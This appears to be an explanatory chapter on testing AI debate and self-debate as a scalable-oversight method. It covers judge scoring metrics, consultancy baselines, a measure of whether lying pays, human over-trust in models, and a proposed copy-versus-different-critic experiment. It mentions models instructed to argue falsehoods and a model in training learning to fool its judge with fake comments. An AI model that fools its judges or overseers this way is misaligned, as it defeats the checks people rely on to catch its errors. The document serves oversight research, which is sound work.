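The leap-year debate is easy to check because a calendar shows which side was right. Researchers test self-debate on questions like this, where they know the answer and the judge may not, and hope that the results carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. Their results depend heavily on how they score the judge and what they compare the debate with.

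### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge who approves every answer without reading it is 80% accurate.

| Judge | Right answers approved (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Approves 80% at random | 64 | 4 | 68% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rejects 15 wrong and 15 right | 65 | 15 | 80% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
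| Rejects 12 wrong and 8 right | 72 | 12 | 84% | 0.75 | 0.50 |

By accuracy, the judge in the third row is no better than the one who approves everything, although it catches three-quarters of the mistakes.

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for approvals and one for rejections. The score for approvals is

2 × right answers approved / (2 × right answers approved + wrong answers approved + right answers rejected)

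For the judge in the last row, this is 144/160, or 0.9. The same formula gives 24/40, or 0.6, for rejections, so the average is 0.75. The judge who approves everything scores 0.89 for approvals but zero for rejections, which averages to 0.44. Elasky and colleagues chose this measure because hearing only the proposer makes judges approve more answers in general, which can raise their accuracy when most answers are right.

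The last judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure from DeepMind's training runs, is

(72 × 12 − 8 × 8) / √(80 × 80 × 20 × 20) = 0.5

The MCC formula gives zero divided by zero for a judge who approves everything, which by convention counts as 0. A judge who guesses also has an expected MCC of about 0, but the macro-F1 of a useless judge depends on how often it approves. Macro-F1 scores are therefore best compared on the same set of answers. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues chose the MCC partly because it falls both when a proposer gets wrong answers approved and when a critic gets right ones rejected.

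Neither measure distinguishes between the judge's two kinds of mistake, approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues consider the first worse in training because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while the second only withholds a reward. Researchers should report how often the judge makes each mistake.

Accuracy is an adequate measure when the judge must choose between one true and one false answer presented in random order, as participants did in Carro and colleagues' study. A tendency to approve answers can't raise accuracy in this setup, but prior knowledge can, so the researchers also recorded each participant's choice before the debate.

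### What to compare a debate with

A debate gives the judge several kinds of help at once, including the model's answer, its reasons and an opponent's objections. Each comparison removes a different part of that help.

| Comparison | What it would mean if debate did better |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | The debaters help in some way |
| The model's answer without an argument | The arguments help, beyond knowing what the model thinks |
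| Open consultancy | An opponent adds something to the model's own defence |
| Assigned consultancy | Hearing both sides beats hearing one that is often false |
| Double consultancy | Competing or replying adds something to hearing both cases |
| The same computing budget, spent without a debate | The benefit isn't just from extra computing |
| A different model as critic | A copy makes a better critic than that model does |

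Assigned consultancy is the easiest baseline for debate to beat. Suppose a judge believes every consultant and the model is right on 90% of questions. The judge is then right 50% of the time if researchers assign the consultant the false answer on half the questions, and 90% of the time if the model chooses which answer to defend. A debate that leaves the judge 75% accurate would score 25 points above assigned consultancy but 15 points below consultancy in which the model chooses.

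Kenton and colleagues included both versions in 2024. In open consultancy, their judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. They also measured the judge's accuracy when it could read the whole text the debaters had, which shows how much room debate has to improve. Judges were no more accurate with a debate than with the full text.

Comparing debate with a simpler method on an equal budget is harder. In Elasky and colleagues' Claude pairing, the budget for one full debate would cover three verdicts on the answer alone, enough for a majority vote. In their own budget test, they used it for a second consultant instead.

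### Does lying pay?

Open consultancy has its own weakness as a comparison, because a judge can do well by trusting the model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a quick test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to more than 90% of school mathematics problems. The judge would therefore be very accurate while providing no oversight, and would keep believing the model if it started to lie.

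They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Researchers run the method twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. Let p<sub>T</sub> be the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p<sub>F</sub> the probability it gives the false answer in the second. The "agent score difference" is

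log p<sub>T</sub> − log p<sub>F</sub>

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the model gets no extra reward for being honest.

When both copies in a self-debate write at the same time, the run with sides swapped is equivalent to the original, because one copy still defends the truth and the other the falsehood. The measure then carries the same information as the judge's confidence in the right answer. Debates between two different models need both runs, because the more persuasive model might win from either side.

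Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and several stronger models as debaters. They scored the results with a squared-error version of the measure, which runs from −2 to 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

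For the simultaneous debates, these scores mean the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% when working alone. That is a much smaller advantage than the comparison with consultancy suggests. The researchers think that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to mislead. But they also told consultants, and not debaters, that their arguments didn't have to be correct, which could explain part of the gap between debate and consultancy.

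In debate, models that were more persuasive overall also gained more from telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues treat this trend as a way to predict how a method will work with more capable models, though it is based on only five debaters.

The measure depends on models lying convincingly when told to. It also can't detect shared errors, because the researchers tell the model which answer is true. Honesty could be a very successful strategy in such a test even if the model would sincerely defend a wrong answer when not told the right one.

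### Judges who already trust the model

A human judge usually has some idea of how reliable the model is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered hard questions better than people alone or the chatbot alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging pattern. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Each extra turn was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of being right. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that cross-examination does harm. But the pattern is consistent with people answering from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise believing the model.

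That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and the model is right on 75% of all questions, including 75% of the rest. Together they score

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%

If the model improves to 95%, the pair scores 96%, so the person adds only one point.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer themselves, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

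In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to a version of GPT-3.5. Half of them had first read model-written arguments for both answers, much as in double consultancy. Those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who had read both arguments did better on the questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always believing the model.

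Recchia and colleagues also examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had earlier given the wrong one. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the person caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model with a firm misconception would contradict itself less often.

The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check it. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

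People in both groups were more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Ten people who worked without any AI were also right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 others.

These experiments didn't test a debate with several turns, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about how promising such methods are. Carro and colleagues' participants did correct their mistakes after a debate, possibly because they read two assigned sides and weren't told which answer the model preferred. When a proposer writes its own answer, as it would in practice, the judge knows from the start what the model thinks. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing this directly by showing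 judges the model's answer before the oversight begins.

They also recommend open consultancy as a standard comparison. They knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Carro and colleagues' later experiment isn't such a test, because it assigned the consultant a side instead of letting it choose.

### Changing only the critic

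To find out whether a copy makes a worse critic than a different model, researchers would have to change only the critic. They would start with two models, A and B, that are about equally good at criticising a third model's answers. Similar exam scores aren't enough to show this, since a model can be better at solving problems than at finding mistakes.

Model A would then answer a large set of questions. A second copy of A and a copy of B would each criticise every answer, with the same instructions, word limit and amount of computation. The same judge, unrelated to either model, would rule on each answer once with each critique, in separate sessions and without knowing which model wrote the critique. The answers must include correct ones, because otherwise a critic that objects to everything would appear to perform well.

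The researchers would then swap the models, so that B answers and both criticise. This removes any remaining difference in skill.

| Wrong answers the judge rejects | A as critic | B as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by A | 40% | 54% |
| Answers written by B | 46% | 48% |

Using a copy as the critic lowers the share of wrong answers the judge rejects by six points on average, from 50% when the models criticise each other to 44% when each criticises its own answers. On A's answers alone, replacing the copy with B raises the share by 14 points, but eight of those points come from B being the better critic, by that much on average.

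*Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a statistical version of this idea for medical questions about images. It tests whether models accept their own mistakes more often than expected, after adjusting for how readily each model accepts wrong answers in general and how convincing each model's mistakes are.

The researchers should also split the results by type of error. Before the debates, they could ask A each question another 20 times. If A is wrong nearly every time, a copy of A probably shares the error. If A is usually right, the original mistake was a slip. A copy should do about as well as B on slips and worse on shared errors. If B also does better on slips, something other than shared errors probably explains its advantage, perhaps how clearly it writes. Recording both whether the critic pointed out the mistake and whether the judge accepted the objection would show when the judge rejected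 a good critique.

Such a test needs many questions. Suppose A is wrong on 20% of them and B shares 40% of those errors. A thousand questions would then yield only 80 shared errors. If judges rejected 5% of these when a copy of A was the critic and 10% when B was, the researchers would need roughly 430 shared errors, or about 5,400 questions, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### How close anyone has come

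Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares how models check their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families, but it includes no debate or separate judge. Jiang and colleagues studied debates between different models without comparing them to self-debates, and their selection of questions excluded any that both models got wrong.

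Song ran the closest test in October 2026, using reviews instead of debates. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Fresh sessions of the same model reviewed them, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. A program then checked which of the 150 errors each review found.

With the same instructions, a single review by GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1%, and one by a fresh copy of Claude had a score of 28.6%. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Combining reviews made more difference: two reviews by copies of Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

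This result may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than any benefit from using a second model. On the 29 pieces with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The Claude reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. Many of these reviews were in English, but the program searched for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of the errors they found.

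The planted errors are a more serious problem for testing self-debate. According to Song's logs, Claude planted them itself and recorded the correct version of each, so it knew enough to recognise them. A test of errors that both sides share has to use mistakes the model makes on its own.

### When nobody knows the answer

A good result on questions with known answers is evidence about the models, judge and kind of question tested. Applying that result to a research plan or a legal opinion means assuming that the critic will still notice mistakes the judge misses and that the judge will still check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test for this on the kind of task they care about before relying on debate, but that test also requires some known correct answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that without a clear right answer, AI judges may find it much harder to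 tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

Without an answer key, developers also can't reliably tell when a model in training starts to fool its judge. Some signs of this in DeepMind's RLAIF runs, such as the model's fake comments, were visible without one, but a model may learn tricks that leave no visible signs.

The judge's confidence is an unreliable sign that a self-debate is working. Carro and colleagues found that people who were very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, whereas Recchia and colleagues found that participants grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them.

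A more direct check is for experts to review a random sample of the verdicts, however long that takes. The arithmetic is the same as for the council's public comments. If the experts are reliable and find no mistakes in 59 randomly chosen approved answers, developers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all approved answers are wrong. The result holds only for the period the sample covers, so developers would need new samples while the model is still training.
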